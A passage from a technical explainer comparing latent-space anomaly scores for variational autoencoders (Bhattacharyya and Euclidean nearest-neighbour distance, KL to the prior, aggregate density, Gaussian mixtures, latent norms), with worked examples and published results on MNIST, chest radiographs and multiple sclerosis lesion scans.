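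B matches the test image perfectly by Euclidean distance and A is clearly different, but the two are almost equally far away by Bhattacharyya distance. A differs from the test image only in its centre. B differs only in its spread, which is five times narrower, so most of the test image's distribution lies outside B's. If B's standard deviation were 0.09 instead of 0.1, its distance would be 0.53, and A would become the nearest neighbour.

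### When the ranking matches Euclidean distance

If every image has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every dimension, the spread term vanishes and

$$D_B = \frac{1}{8\sigma^2}\sum_j (\mu_{1j}-\mu_{2j})^2.$$

This is squared Euclidean distance times a constant, so the two scores rank all images identically.

Suppose instead that the variance differs between dimensions but is the same for all images. The spread term still vanishes, and

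$$D_B = \sum_j \frac{(\mu_{1j}-\mu_{2j})^2}{8\sigma_j^2}.$$

The result is a weighted Euclidean distance that gives more weight to dimensions in which the encoder's variance is smaller. This weighting can change which training image is nearest. Suppose the variances are 0.05 and 0.5 in two dimensions, and two training images have means that differ from the test image's by (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). The first image is nearer by Euclidean distance, but the second is nearer by Bhattacharyya distance, at 0.25 against 0.63.

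Shared variances are not an artificial assumption. If the decoder is linear and the pixel noise is Gaussian with variance $\tau^2$, the encoder variance that maximises the ELBO is

$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert a_j\rVert^2/\tau^2},$$

where $a_j$ is the change in the pixels when latent dimension $j$ increases by 1. The image itself does not appear in the formula, so every image should get the same variances. In a real VAE the decoder is curved, and the best variance depends on how strongly it responds near that image's encoding.

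One can also work out how far the rankings can diverge when variances differ between images. Suppose that all encoder variances, for training and test images alike, lie between $a$ and $b$, and that there are $d$ dimensions. Let $E$ be a test image's Euclidean distance to the nearest training mean and $D$ its smallest Bhattacharyya distance to any training image. Putting the extreme variances into the formula gives

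$$\frac{E^2}{8b} \;\le\; D \;\le\; \frac{E^2}{8a} + \frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{a+b}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

Two test images with Euclidean scores $E_1 < E_2$ must therefore keep that order under Bhattacharyya distance if

$$E_2^2 > \frac{b}{a}E_1^2 + 4bd\,\ln\frac{a+b}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

With ten dimensions and variances between 0.04 and 0.06, an image 1 unit from its nearest training mean always scores lower than an image more than 1.25 units away. If the variances range from 0.04 to 0.5, it is certain to score lower only than images more than about 5 units away. The two scores can therefore rank images very differently only if the encoder variances differ widely. When Vasilev and colleagues treated each MNIST digit in turn as novel, the AUROCs of the two scores differed by less than 0.05 for every digit.

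### The opposite weighting to Mahalanobis distance

Both Mahalanobis and Bhattacharyya distance divide differences by a variance, but they use different variances. Mahalanobis distance uses the variance of the encoder means across training images. Bhattacharyya distance uses the variance within each encoder distribution. As derived earlier, the two ideally add up to 1 in each dimension, so when one is large the other is small. With encoder variances shared across images, the weights on a squared difference in the means are:

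| Dimension | Encoder variance | Mahalanobis weight | Bhattacharyya weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily used | 0.05 | 1.05 | 2.5 |
| Slightly used | 0.9 | 10 | 0.14 |
| Collapsed | nearly 1 | about 26,000 | 0.125 |

The collapsed dimensions that cause trouble for Mahalanobis distance therefore barely affect the Bhattacharyya distance, so there is no need to remove them or add a ridge term. A difference of 0.05 in one of them adds 0.0003 to the Bhattacharyya distance, but 65 to the squared Mahalanobis distance.

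The drawback is that the Bhattacharyya distance is less sensitive to unusual positions in slightly used dimensions. In the previous section's example, an image with a mean of 1.5 in such a dimension was 4.74 standard deviations from the training centre. The same difference adds only 0.31 to the image's Bhattacharyya distance from a training image at that centre. Which weighting detects more OOD images depends on where their encodings differ from those of familiar images, which can't be determined from the formulas.

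### Computing the score

The detector works like the Euclidean nearest-neighbour detector but also keeps the variances:

1. Encode all $N$ training images and store the mean and variance of every latent dimension.
2. Encode the new image to get its means and variances.
3. Compute $D_B$ between the new image's encoder distribution and that of each training image.
4. Use the smallest of these distances as the score.

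As with Euclidean distance, one can take the $k$-th smallest distance instead.

Keeping the variances doubles the memory that the Euclidean version needs, to about 13 megabytes for 32 latent dimensions and 50,000 training images. Each squared difference also requires a division and a logarithm. A graphics processor can do this easily, but standard software for Euclidean nearest-neighbour search can't speed it up directly, because the weight on each dimension depends on the pair of images being compared. One workaround is to divide each latent dimension by its average encoder standard deviation, find a few hundred near neighbours by Euclidean distance, and compute $D_B$ only for those. This can miss the true nearest neighbour if the variances differ a lot between images.

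### The encoder's variances on unfamiliar images

The weak point of this score is the variances of a new image. The encoder is fitted only on training images, and the ELBO does not constrain what it outputs for an OOD image. The linear case casts doubt on whether the encoder would output large variances for images unlike the training data, because the best variance in that case is the same for every image.

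Experiments on non-linear VAEs are consistent with this. Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024), in *Remedying uncertainty representations in visual inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, measured the encoder standard deviation averaged over latent dimensions. For a VAE trained on MNIST, this average did not rise when they fed in chest X-rays or scrambled digits. For a VAE trained on chest X-rays, it stayed low and nearly constant as they gradually blurred the test images or added pixel noise, even after the original image had become unrecognisable. They also blended pairs of digits, expecting the uncertainty to peak somewhere in the middle, but found such a peak for only 14 of the 45 pairs. Leaving dropout on at test time, a common way to estimate a network's uncertainty, did not correct the OOD or the blending results.

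An average over dimensions could hide changes in opposite directions, which Bhattacharyya distance would reflect. Still, these results give little reason to expect a standard VAE's variances to reveal an OOD image whose mean is typical of in-distribution images.

Catoni and colleagues fix the problem by adding a latent variable that multiplies the decoder's whole output. An image that matches its reconstruction poorly gets a small multiplier, and its encoder distribution then moves towards the prior, so its standard deviations increase. The average did rise for OOD images in this modified VAE, and training took about 10% longer.

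Larger variances would not necessarily help a Bhattacharyya detector, though, because they also shrink the mean term. In one dimension, let the training image have variance $w$, the test image variance $v$, and the means differ by $\Delta$. Differentiating the formula shows that increasing $v$ raises the distance only if

$$v - \frac{w^2}{v} > \Delta^2.$$

When a training image's encoding has standard deviation 0.2 and a test image's grows from 0.2 to 1, the distance between them rises from 0 to 0.48 if their means coincide, but falls from 28 to 2.6 if the means are 3 apart. The distance falls whenever the means are more than about 0.41 apart, so beyond that gap the greater uncertainty makes the test image look more familiar.

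In many dimensions, the Bhattacharyya distance can rank an image with a very uncertain encoding as closer to the training data than a typical in-distribution image. Suppose 50,000 training images have encoder means spread like a standard Gaussian in 20 dimensions, with standard deviations of 0.2. A new image from the same source typically lies about 3 units from the nearest training mean and scores about 30. An image whose encoder distribution equals the prior, the most uncertain result possible in this setting, scores only about 10. This score is therefore a poor match for a VAE whose standard deviations reflect uncertainty well, and it would make more sense to use those standard deviations as a separate signal.

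A simple precaution for an ordinary VAE is to leave the new image's variances out. One can average the encoder variances over the training images, giving one number $\bar\sigma_j^2$ per dimension, and use

$$\min_i \sum_j \frac{(\mu_j - \mu_j^{(i)})^2}{8\bar\sigma_j^2},$$

where $\mu^{(i)}$ is the encoder mean of training image $i$. This keeps the emphasis on informative dimensions, works with ordinary Euclidean search software after rescaling, and does not depend on how the encoder extrapolates. Comparing it with the full Bhattacharyya score on held-out data is a direct test of whether the individual variances contribute anything.

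### How later detectors use the variances

Yu, Li and colleagues (2021) ran a related test in *Exploring the Intrinsic Probability Distribution for Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection*. Hyperspectral images record around 200 wavelengths at each pixel, and the aim was to find objects such as aircraft in aerial scenes. Their VAE encodes each pixel as a Gaussian, and the detector compares it with the average Gaussian of the surrounding pixels. The comparison uses Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Without correlations between dimensions it is

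$$W^2 = \sum_j (\mu_{1j}-\mu_{2j})^2 + \sum_j (\sigma_{1j}-\sigma_{2j})^2.$$

In the worked example, $W$ is 1 for training image A and 0.4 for B, so it ranks them in the same order as Euclidean distance does. Yu and colleagues put an adjustable weight on the standard-deviation part and found that detection was strong only when the weight was zero. Their final detector uses only the means.

That is evidence against treating a difference in standard deviation as a sign of novelty. It is weaker evidence against Bhattacharyya distance as a whole, because Wasserstein distance doesn't divide the mean differences by the variances and so doesn't test the variances as weights. The VAE had also trained on every pixel in the scene, including the anomalies, so its standard deviations for the anomalies were not extrapolations.

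Other detectors do not use the variances. Albu, Enescu and Malagò note in *Tumour Detection in Brain MRIs by Computing Dissimilarities in the Latent Space* that a VAE allows encodings to be compared as distributions, but their experiments use the Euclidean distance between means. *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* (2026) averages the Euclidean distances to the three nearest training means. Bhattacharyya distance between Gaussian encodings appears in *Enhancing Few-Shot Classification of Benchmark and Disaster Imagery with ABHFA-Net* (2025), but the task there is to classify images from a handful of labelled examples.

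Ando, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable pap smear cell representation for cervical cancer screening*, trained VAEs on images of normal cells and fitted a single Gaussian to the latent space. Its covariance is the covariance of the encoder means plus the average encoder variance of the normal images. The method scores a new cell against this Gaussian using only the cell's encoder mean, a compromise that ignores the cell's own encoder variances. The best model for high-grade lesions reached an AUROC of 0.92.

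Adding the average encoder variance also raises the fitted variances of collapsed dimensions to nearly 1, so these dimensions no longer dominate the distance. However, the score loses the extra sensitivity that Mahalanobis distance has in slightly used dimensions.

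## Estimating how densely training images fill the latent space

A density score estimates how much probability the training encodings place around the new image's position, whereas distance to the centre doesn't account for the shape of the training data and distance to the nearest training image depends on one neighbour. The version that needs the least computation uses the prior, which is already available, as the estimate. The other versions average the encoder distributions of the training images or fit a Gaussian mixture to the encodings.

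### KL to the prior

This score is the KL term of the ELBO, $\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$, computed for the new image alone. Vasilev and colleagues propose it because training pulls the encoder distributions of familiar images towards the prior, so those of unfamiliar images might diverge more from the prior. Computing the score takes only one run of the encoder and no stored encodings.

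However, the prior can be a poor description of where the training images lie. Suppose a VAE has one latent dimension. Half the training images have mean −1, the other half have mean 1, and every standard deviation is 0.2. The aggregate encoder distribution then has mean 0 and variance 1.04, almost the same as the prior, but hardly any of its probability lies near 0. Three new images, also with standard deviation 0.2, get these scores:

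| Encoder mean | KL to the prior | Negative log of aggregate density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 1.1 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 50.0 |

The image at 0 looks more familiar than the training images when scored by KL divergence to the prior. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains* (2025) calls regions like the one around 0 "holes in the aggregated posterior". Its two remedies are to learn a Gaussian mixture as the prior during training, or to estimate the density of the encodings separately and compute the score from that.

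Holes are not necessarily a sign of bad training. Write $q_Y$ for the aggregate encoder distribution. Averaged over the $N$ training images, KL to the prior splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x^{(i)})\,\|\,p\big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x^{(i)})\,\|\,q_Y\big) + \mathrm{KL}(q_Y\,\|\,p).$$

The first term on the right can't exceed $\log N$, because $q_Y$ is everywhere at least $1/N$ times each image's own distribution. For 50,000 images, $\log N$ is 10.8. Suppose a VAE has 64 latent dimensions, each with an encoder variance of 0.05 and encoder means of variance 0.95. The total variance in each dimension is 1, as in the prior, but the KL divergence of each image's distribution from the prior averages 96. The divergence of the aggregate distribution from the prior must therefore be at least 85.

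Familiar images have a high KL in this example because the encoder needs narrow distributions to record detail. If the encoder output the prior for an image, that image would score 0, the lowest possible value, even though its encoding would contain no information about it.

The score also combines an encoding's position and spread. In one dimension, an encoding with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2 has almost the same KL (1.13) as one with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1. *Multi-Mode Quantum Annealing for Generative Representation Learning with Boltzmann Priors* (2026) avoids this by splitting the KL of a VAE with a learned prior. One score is the expected energy, which is high when the prior gives the encoding low probability, and another is the entropy, which measures the spread. The paper predicts that OOD images will get unusually narrow distributions. This is doubtful for a standard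 VAE, since Catoni and colleagues found that the average standard deviation barely changed on OOD images.

*Density-Informed VAE (DiVAE)* (2025) evaluates KL by subtracting its average on MNIST, the training data, from its average on Fashion-MNIST. A positive difference is encouraging, but a few very high values on Fashion-MNIST could produce it even if KL ranked most pairs of images from the two datasets in the wrong order.

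### The aggregate density behaves like a nearest-neighbour distance

The second score uses the training encodings directly. Vasilev and colleagues evaluate the aggregate encoder distribution at the new image's encoder mean:

$$q_Y(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q(z|x^{(i)}), \qquad \text{score} = -q_Y(\mu).$$

Taking the logarithm leaves the ranking unchanged and makes the formula easier to interpret:

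$$-\log q_Y(\mu) = \log N - \log \sum_i e^{-E_i},$$

$$E_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left[\frac{(\mu_j - \mu_j^{(i)})^2}{(\sigma_j^{(i)})^2} + \log\,(\sigma_j^{(i)})^2 + \log 2\pi\right].$$

When the encoder variances are small, the exponential turns small differences in distance into huge differences in density. Suppose the two nearest training means are 1 and 1.1 units away. With standard deviations of 0.1 in every dimension, the nearer image contributes about 36,000 times as much to the sum as the other. With standard deviations of 0.5, it contributes only 1.5 times as much. In the first case one training image dominates the sum, and

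$$-\log q_Y(\mu) \approx \log N + \min_i E_i.$$

The score is then the squared distance to the nearest neighbour, scaled by that neighbour's variances, plus a term for the size of those variances. Even when no single term dominates, the score lies between $\min_i E_i$ and $\min_i E_i + \log N$. For 50,000 training images, $\log N$ is about 10.8, so if the smallest $E_i$ of two new images differ by more than that, the image with the larger value scores higher.

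The dominant image is not always the nearest by Euclidean distance. Suppose that, in ten dimensions, image A has standard deviations of 0.1 and lies 0.6 units away, while image B has standard deviations of 0.2 and lies 0.7 units away. Without the constant, $E$ is 18.0 − 23.0 = −5.0 for A and 6.1 − 16.1 = −10.0 for B. B contributes about 140 times as much because A's narrow distribution has dropped almost to zero at that distance.

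Unlike Bhattacharyya distance, this score uses only the variances of the training images, so it doesn't depend on the variance the encoder outputs for an unfamiliar image. If all images share the same variances, the approximation ranks images exactly as Bhattacharyya distance does.

In practice one should compute the score in logarithms. In the earlier example with 20 latent dimensions and standard deviations of 0.2, a typical new in-distribution image lay about 3 units from its nearest training mean. Its aggregate density is around $10^{-50}$, and single-precision arithmetic rounds anything below about $10^{-45}$ to zero. Familiar and unfamiliar images would all tie. The standard remedy is to factor out the largest term:

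$$\log \sum_i e^{-E_i} = -E_{\min} + \log \sum_i e^{E_{\min} - E_i}.$$

The largest term in the remaining sum is exactly 1, so the sum can't vanish.

Averaging small bumps around data points gives a kernel density estimate. Statisticians normally choose the width of the bumps to fit held-out data, but here the width results from training the autoencoder to reconstruct images. The width matters because very narrow bumps rank images by distance to the nearest training point, while very wide ones rank them by distance to the centre of the training data.

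Järve and colleagues fitted a kernel density estimate to the internal features of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Its AUROC on clearly different datasets was only 0.61, compared with 0.93 for nearest neighbours on the same features. A badly chosen kernel width could explain much of that gap.

### Fitting a Gaussian mixture

A mixture replaces the $N$ narrow bumps with $K$ broader Gaussians:

$$-\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(\mu;\, m_k, S_k),$$

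where $\pi_k$ is the weight of component $k$, and $m_k$ and $S_k$ are its mean and covariance. The usual fitting procedure alternates between estimating how strongly each training image belongs to each component and refitting the components. With $K = 1$, the score ranks images exactly as Mahalanobis distance does. More components can follow separate clusters or a curved cloud without class labels, and one can choose $K$ by the log-density of held-out in-distribution images.

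A mixture fitted to encoder means has the same problem with collapsed dimensions as Mahalanobis distance. Fitting it to random draws from the encoder distributions avoids this, because a collapsed dimension then has a variance close to 1. Full covariances also take a lot of data to estimate, because three components in 256 dimensions have about 99,000 distinct covariance entries.

In DataEval's tutorial *Identify out-of-distribution samples*, an autoencoder with a mixture detected fewer novel images than one without. Both trained on 10,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 to 7, with 8 and 9 treated as novel. The plain autoencoder, scored by reconstruction error, detected 27.4% of the novel digits. The other took 70% of its score from a three-component mixture in its 256-dimensional latent space and detected 16.3%. Part of the drop may come from the threshold, which accepted 94.3% of familiar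 test digits with the mixture and 92.7% without it. Each network trained for only three passes through the data, so this is weak evidence against mixtures in general.

Using classifier features, Järve and colleagues found that a mixture detected clearly different datasets worse than a single Gaussian for CIFAR-10 (0.65 against 0.75) but better for CIFAR-100 (0.75 against 0.67).

### The shell effect

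A standard Gaussian in many dimensions has few samples near its dense centre, as noted earlier, because volume grows so fast with distance. The density falls with distance $r$ from the origin as $e^{-r^2/2}$, but the volume available at that distance grows as $r^{d-1}$. The share of points at distance $r$ is proportional to the product,

$$r^{d-1} e^{-r^2/2},$$

which peaks at $\sqrt{d-1}$. The squared distance has mean $d$ and variance $2d$, so the distance itself is about $\sqrt{d}$, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2d}/(2\sqrt{d}) \approx 0.7$ whatever the dimension.

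In 64 dimensions, nearly all the mass therefore lies about 8 units from the origin, give or take 0.7. Only about 3 points in a million lie within 5 units of the origin, although the density at the origin is about 80 trillion times the density 8 units away.

An OOD image encoded near the origin therefore passes both a one-sided test on distance from the centre and a test on KL to the prior. In the 64-dimensional example above, familiar images have an average KL of 96, while an image encoded at the origin with the same variances has a KL of 65. A mixture has the same weakness at the centre of each component.

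As a formula, the two-sided remedy is

$$\text{score} = \big|\,\lVert\mu\rVert - r_0\,\big|,$$

where $r_0$ is the average distance of the training means from the origin. Huang and colleagues justify this as a fast approximation to the distance from the training encodings, and their detector joins the norm $\lVert\mu\rVert$ to reconstruction error. A more general version is the typicality test, which accepts an input if its log-density is close to the average log-density of the distribution. For a standard Gaussian the two tests are closely related, because the log-density depends only on the distance from the origin.

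One should measure $r_0$ on the training images and not set it to $\sqrt{d}$. Encoder means vary less than draws from the encoder distributions, so they form a smaller shell. If the aggregate variance is 1 in each dimension and the means are centred on the origin,

$$r_0^2 \approx \sum_j \left(1 - \mathbb{E}_x[\sigma_j^2]\right).$$

Suppose 16 of the 64 dimensions have an average encoder variance of 0.05 and the other 48 have collapsed. The encoder means then lie about 3.9 units from the origin instead of 8. A detector with $r_0 = 8$ would flag nearly every familiar image as out-of-distribution and give its best score to an image about twice as far from the origin as the training images.

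The two-sided score still ignores direction. Training images cover the shell only sparsely, so an OOD image can have the right norm but still lie far from all of them. Nearest-neighbour distance can detect that case, so the two scores complement each other.

### Latent norms on chest radiographs

A one-sided norm can still work if most unfamiliar images land outside the shell. Nakao, Hanaoka and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Unsupervised Deep Anomaly Detection in Chest Radiographs*, using 29,684 frontal chest X-rays labelled by radiologists. Their model combines a VAE with a generative adversarial network, in which a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones and so pushes the generator to make more realistic images. The encoder outputs a single 128-dimensional code for each image, and another network pushes the distribution of the training images' codes towards a standard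 Gaussian. They score each image by the length of its code.

They trained on 6,853 normal images and repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data. Each test set had 15,221 images, most of them abnormal:

| Score and type of abnormality | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Code norm, all abnormalities | 0.752 |
| Code norm, opacities suggesting pneumonia | 0.838 |
| Code norm, other abnormalities | 0.704 |
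| Reconstruction error, all abnormalities | 0.630 |

On average, the norm detected 67.2% of abnormal images and wrongly flagged 28.5% of normal ones. That false alarm rate is far too high for diagnosis, though the norm might help order a queue of images for review.

The largest norms came from rotated or colour-inverted images and from images with a small or off-centre field of view, mostly of children. The smallest came from correctly positioned chests that looked alike, mostly without large lesions. Small norms therefore indicated ordinary images here, and a two-sided score might have done worse.

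The comparison with reconstruction error favours the norm because Nakao and colleagues trained for 50 epochs and kept the version with the best AUROC for the norm on a validation set. That set included 6,631 abnormal images, which a detector trained purely on normal data would not have. Research has since broadened. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 149 studies into methods that use reconstruction, feature embeddings, self-supervised learning or large pre-trained models.

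### Density depends on the coordinates

A more basic objection applies even to a perfect density estimate. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the principle that relabelling the data should not change which items are anomalies. If an invertible function $f$ converts each latent point $z$ into new coordinates, no information disappears, but the density changes:

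$$p_{\text{new}}(f(z)) = \frac{p(z)}{\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right|}.$$

Stretching a region lowers its density, and squeezing it does the opposite. A one-dimensional standard Gaussian has density 0.40 at 0 and 0.05 at 2. If new coordinates stretch the axis tenfold around 0 and leave lengths around 2 unchanged, the densities become 0.04 and 0.05, so the second point now has the higher density.

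Le Lan and Dinh prove that suitable coordinates can give the points almost any set of positive densities. Other coordinates make the density uniform, so it can't be used to distinguish any point from the others.

Requiring the encodings to follow a fixed distribution such as the prior does not solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh construct a continuous invertible map in two or more dimensions that leaves the overall distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of any two chosen points. An encoder could therefore match the prior perfectly and still give an unfamiliar image the density of a familiar one.

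In another of their examples, nearly all pixels in a picture are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. People looking at the picture would pick out the white pixels. But the white pixels occupy such a small range of colour values that their density equals that of the black ones, so a perfect density model flags only the dark grey pixels.

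Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance also change under nonlinear changes of coordinates, so the objection is not a reason to prefer them. Mahalanobis distance and density keep their rankings under linear changes. KL to the prior and Bhattacharyya distance depend on ratios of densities, so they don't change under any invertible map of the latent space, provided one transforms both distributions. But KL to the prior still compares the image with the prior, not with the training data.

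Le Lan and Dinh recommend density ratios, which divide the density of the training data by that of a background distribution representing a guess about what anomalies look like. The ratio doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but the user has to make that guess.

Using a plain density score amounts to assuming that the background density is constant. Järve and colleagues showed that density is the best possible score when OOD data is uniform. Their result holds in any space, and they suspect that some change of coordinates always makes OOD data uniform, but they leave the question open. For a VAE, the practical question is whether OOD images spread out fairly evenly in its latent space or gather where the training images are.

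Another option is to replace the log-likelihood with its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, as *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) does. Changing the data coordinates adds a term to the log-likelihood that does not depend on the parameters, so the term disappears from the gradient. The paper proves a similar result for the ELBO.

Le Lan and Dinh mainly conclude that even perfect density estimation can't guarantee good anomaly detection. They describe concurrent work that instead blames the observed failures on poorly estimated models, assuming that in-distribution and OOD data never overlap. They reply that even slight Gaussian noise makes the two distributions overlap. A review chapter, *Machine Learning* (2025), repeats their main conclusion.

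### Density in the features of pre-trained encoders

Density estimates are not guaranteed to detect out-of-distribution images, but they can work well in a good representation space. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) estimated density with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into data step by step. The model wrongly gave SVHN images higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images when trained on raw CIFAR-10 pixels, but ranked the two datasets correctly when trained on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier.

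They then used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as the familiar data and averaged the AUROC over four OOD datasets. All three encoders had learned from images without labels:

| Encoder | Diffusion density | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 |
| DINO | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 |

Changing the encoder affected detection far more than changing the score. The density score beat nearest neighbours with one supervised encoder (0.952 against 0.925) but did worse with five others. Among density models trained on DINOv2 features with different settings, those that fitted the familiar data better also detected OOD images better.

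A density model that fits poorly can detect OOD images less accurately than simpler methods. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion density model on classifier features. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.92 for clearly different datasets, close to the 0.93 for nearest neighbours. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it scored only 0.52 for similar-looking OOD images, while nearest neighbours scored 0.82 and a single Gaussian 0.71. The researchers suggest that the model was too small or needed longer training.

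Density is easier to estimate in a VAE's 32 latent dimensions than in the hundreds or thousands of features these encoders output. But a VAE learns to reproduce pixels, so its latent space may not separate images by content as well as DINOv2's features do. If an encoder discards a difference between images, a more elaborate density model can't recover it.

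## Which score works best in direct comparisons

Vasilev and colleagues compared 19 VAE scores on brain scans and some of them on handwritten digits. On the digits, nearest-neighbour distance in latent space clearly beat reconstruction error and KL to the prior, but Euclidean and Bhattacharyya distance performed too similarly to rank. The comparison left out Mahalanobis distance, so the evidence for it comes from radar signals and image classifiers. No published study appears to have tested all three distances on the same image VAE.

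### Handwritten digits

Vasilev and colleagues treated each MNIST digit in turn as novel. They trained a small convolutional VAE on 80% of the images of the other nine digits, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on every image of the novel digit. The table gives the AUROC for each novel digit, with the average over all ten in the last column:

| Score (latent dimensions) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Mean |
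|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, encodings (64) | .922 | .528 | .965 | .877 | .870 | .876 | .872 | .803 | .772 | .637 | .812 |
| Bhattacharyya, encodings (64) | .925 | .480 | .966 | .882 | .869 | .855 | .868 | .815 | .802 | .641 | .810 |
| Euclidean, decoder outputs (48) | .935 | .472 | .958 | .797 | .759 | .869 | .863 | .744 | .805 | .601 | .780 |
| Bhattacharyya, decoder outputs (48) | .926 | .501 | .954 | .792 | .765 | .866 | .847 | .737 | .784 | .597 | .777 |
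| Reconstruction probability | .917 | .136 | .921 | .781 | .808 | .862 | .848 | .596 | .895 | .545 | .731 |
| Reconstruction error (24) | .941 | .332 | .887 | .768 | .559 | .738 | .673 | .514 | .712 | .467 | .659 |
| Linear PCA | .785 | .205 | .798 | .632 | .682 | .627 | .733 | .512 | .493 | .410 | .588 |
| KL to the prior (64) | .395 | .146 | .637 | .498 | .459 | .144 | .358 | .626 | .792 | .512 | .457 |

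All four distance scores use the nearest training image. The decoder-output scores compare the new image's reconstruction with those of training images. Reconstruction probability, an earlier VAE method by An and Cho, averages how probable the image is under several reconstructions. PCA (principal component analysis) is a linear form of compression.

Both latent distances beat reconstruction error on every digit except 0. The difference is largest for the digit 4, where Euclidean distance reaches 0.870 and reconstruction error only 0.559. Vasilev and colleagues suggest that blurry reconstructions may explain the weaker results, since blur adds error to familiar images too. Reconstruction error averages 0.66, but this may understate how well reconstruction can work, because An and Cho's version averages 0.73 and has the best result of all on the digit 8.

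KL to the prior falls below 0.5 on six digits. When the novel digit is 1 or 5, a familiar image has the higher score about 85% of the time. *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, a TU Delft thesis, found that OOD inputs mostly land in empty "holes" in a VAE's latent space. This likely explains the low results, because KL to the prior can be low in those holes, as in the earlier example with two clusters. KL does beat Euclidean distance on the digit 8, but someone without examples of the novel digit could not have known that in advance.

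No score detects the digit 1. The best result is 0.528, barely better than guessing, and most methods rank the ones as more familiar than the training digits. Vasilev and colleagues repeat An and Cho's explanation that more complex digits contain strokes resembling a 1, so the VAE learns to represent ones without training on any. They conclude that every method is prone to fail when the training data already contain the features of the novel images. A different distance formula is unlikely to fix this, because the problem lies in the encoding.

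The MNIST table also lacks a baseline that uses the nearest-neighbour distance between raw images. Its results therefore show which VAE score is better, but not whether using a VAE improves on comparing the images directly. *Anomaly scores for generative models* (2019) cites an earlier comparison in which this nearest-neighbour method frequently beat detectors based on VAEs and generative adversarial networks. *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure* (2026) lists pixel-space nearest neighbours as the baseline for the same search in latent space.

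### Whether the small gaps mean anything

Bhattacharyya distance does better on six digits and Euclidean distance on four. If each digit were a coin flip between the two, a split at least this uneven would occur about 75% of the time. Euclidean distance has a higher average by only 0.002, and that lead comes entirely from the digit 1, where both scores are close to guessing. Without that digit, Bhattacharyya distance averages 0.847 and Euclidean distance 0.844.

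On individual digits, many of the gaps in AUROC are 0.005 or less. With roughly 7,000 novel and 12,600 familiar test images, the standard error of an AUROC due to the random choice of images is about 0.002 to 0.004 for most digits. The error in the difference between two scores is probably smaller, because both rank the same images and so share much of their sampling error.

That calculation leaves out the variation from retraining the network with a different random seed. Vasilev and colleagues report a single value for each digit, so their table doesn't show how large this variation is. A gap of 0.003 on one digit is therefore no reason to prefer either distance. The larger gaps, such as 0.030 for the digit 8, might be real, but neither distance is better in all of them.

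The advantage over reconstruction error is better supported. It averages 0.15, and if either score were equally likely to win each experiment, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur only about 2% of the time. This figure is rough because the ten experiments share most of their training images.

### Multiple sclerosis lesions

In their main experiment, Vasilev and colleagues looked for multiple sclerosis lesions in diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue. They trained on scans of 20 healthy volunteers, validated on six more, and tested on three patients. Each sample was a single voxel (a small block of the scan) described by 46 measurements, with no information about its neighbours. The test scans contained more than 5 million brain voxels. Human raters had marked about 55,000 of these as lesions using a different type of scan.

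| Score | Latent dimensions | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, raw measurements | none | .859 | .838 | .884 | .860 |
| Nearest neighbour, Euclidean | 16 | .893 | .831 | .890 | .871 |
| Nearest neighbour, Bhattacharyya | 16 | .888 | .835 | .893 | .872 |
| Aggregate density | 24 | .860 | .815 | .880 | .852 |
| KL to the prior | 16 | .803 | .773 | .812 | .796 |
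| Reconstruction error | 24 | .857 | .841 | .882 | .860 |
| Reconstruction to nearest raw training voxel | 16 | .893 | .852 | .897 | .881 |
| Full VAE loss | 16 | .895 | .856 | .852 | .868 |
| Full VAE loss, several-sample variant | 16 | .897 | .867 | .873 | .879 |

This comparison includes the raw-data baseline, which the latent distances beat less convincingly than they beat the other scores on MNIST. Euclidean distance improves on the baseline by 0.034 on the first scan and 0.006 on the third, but falls 0.007 short of it on the second. Bhattacharyya distance also falls short on the second scan. The millions of voxels come from only three patients, and the gain varies too much between patients to show that encoding the data helps in general.

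The distance from the new voxel's VAE reconstruction to the nearest raw training voxel is the only score in the table that beats the baseline on all three scans. It requires the decoder and the original training data, whereas the latent distances need only the encoder and the stored encodings.

The full VAE loss (the negated ELBO) also does well. Its several-sample variant has the highest AUROC of any score on the first two scans, though it falls below the baseline on the third. Essentially the same score reached an AUROC of only 0.08 when CIFAR-10 was the familiar dataset and SVHN the novel one. One plausible reason for the difference is that a voxel has only 46 measurements, all of the same kind, whereas an image has thousands of pixels whose smoothness and contrast can dominate the likelihood. The scan results are a good reason to try the full loss on short measurement vectors, but not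 to trust it on photographs.

KL divergence to the prior works much better here than on MNIST, averaging 0.80, but is still well below the baseline. Averaging decoder distributions over all training voxels gave the weakest results of the experiment (0.753, 0.587 and 0.649). This could be partly because the published formula does not take logarithms, so tiny densities are rounded to zero.

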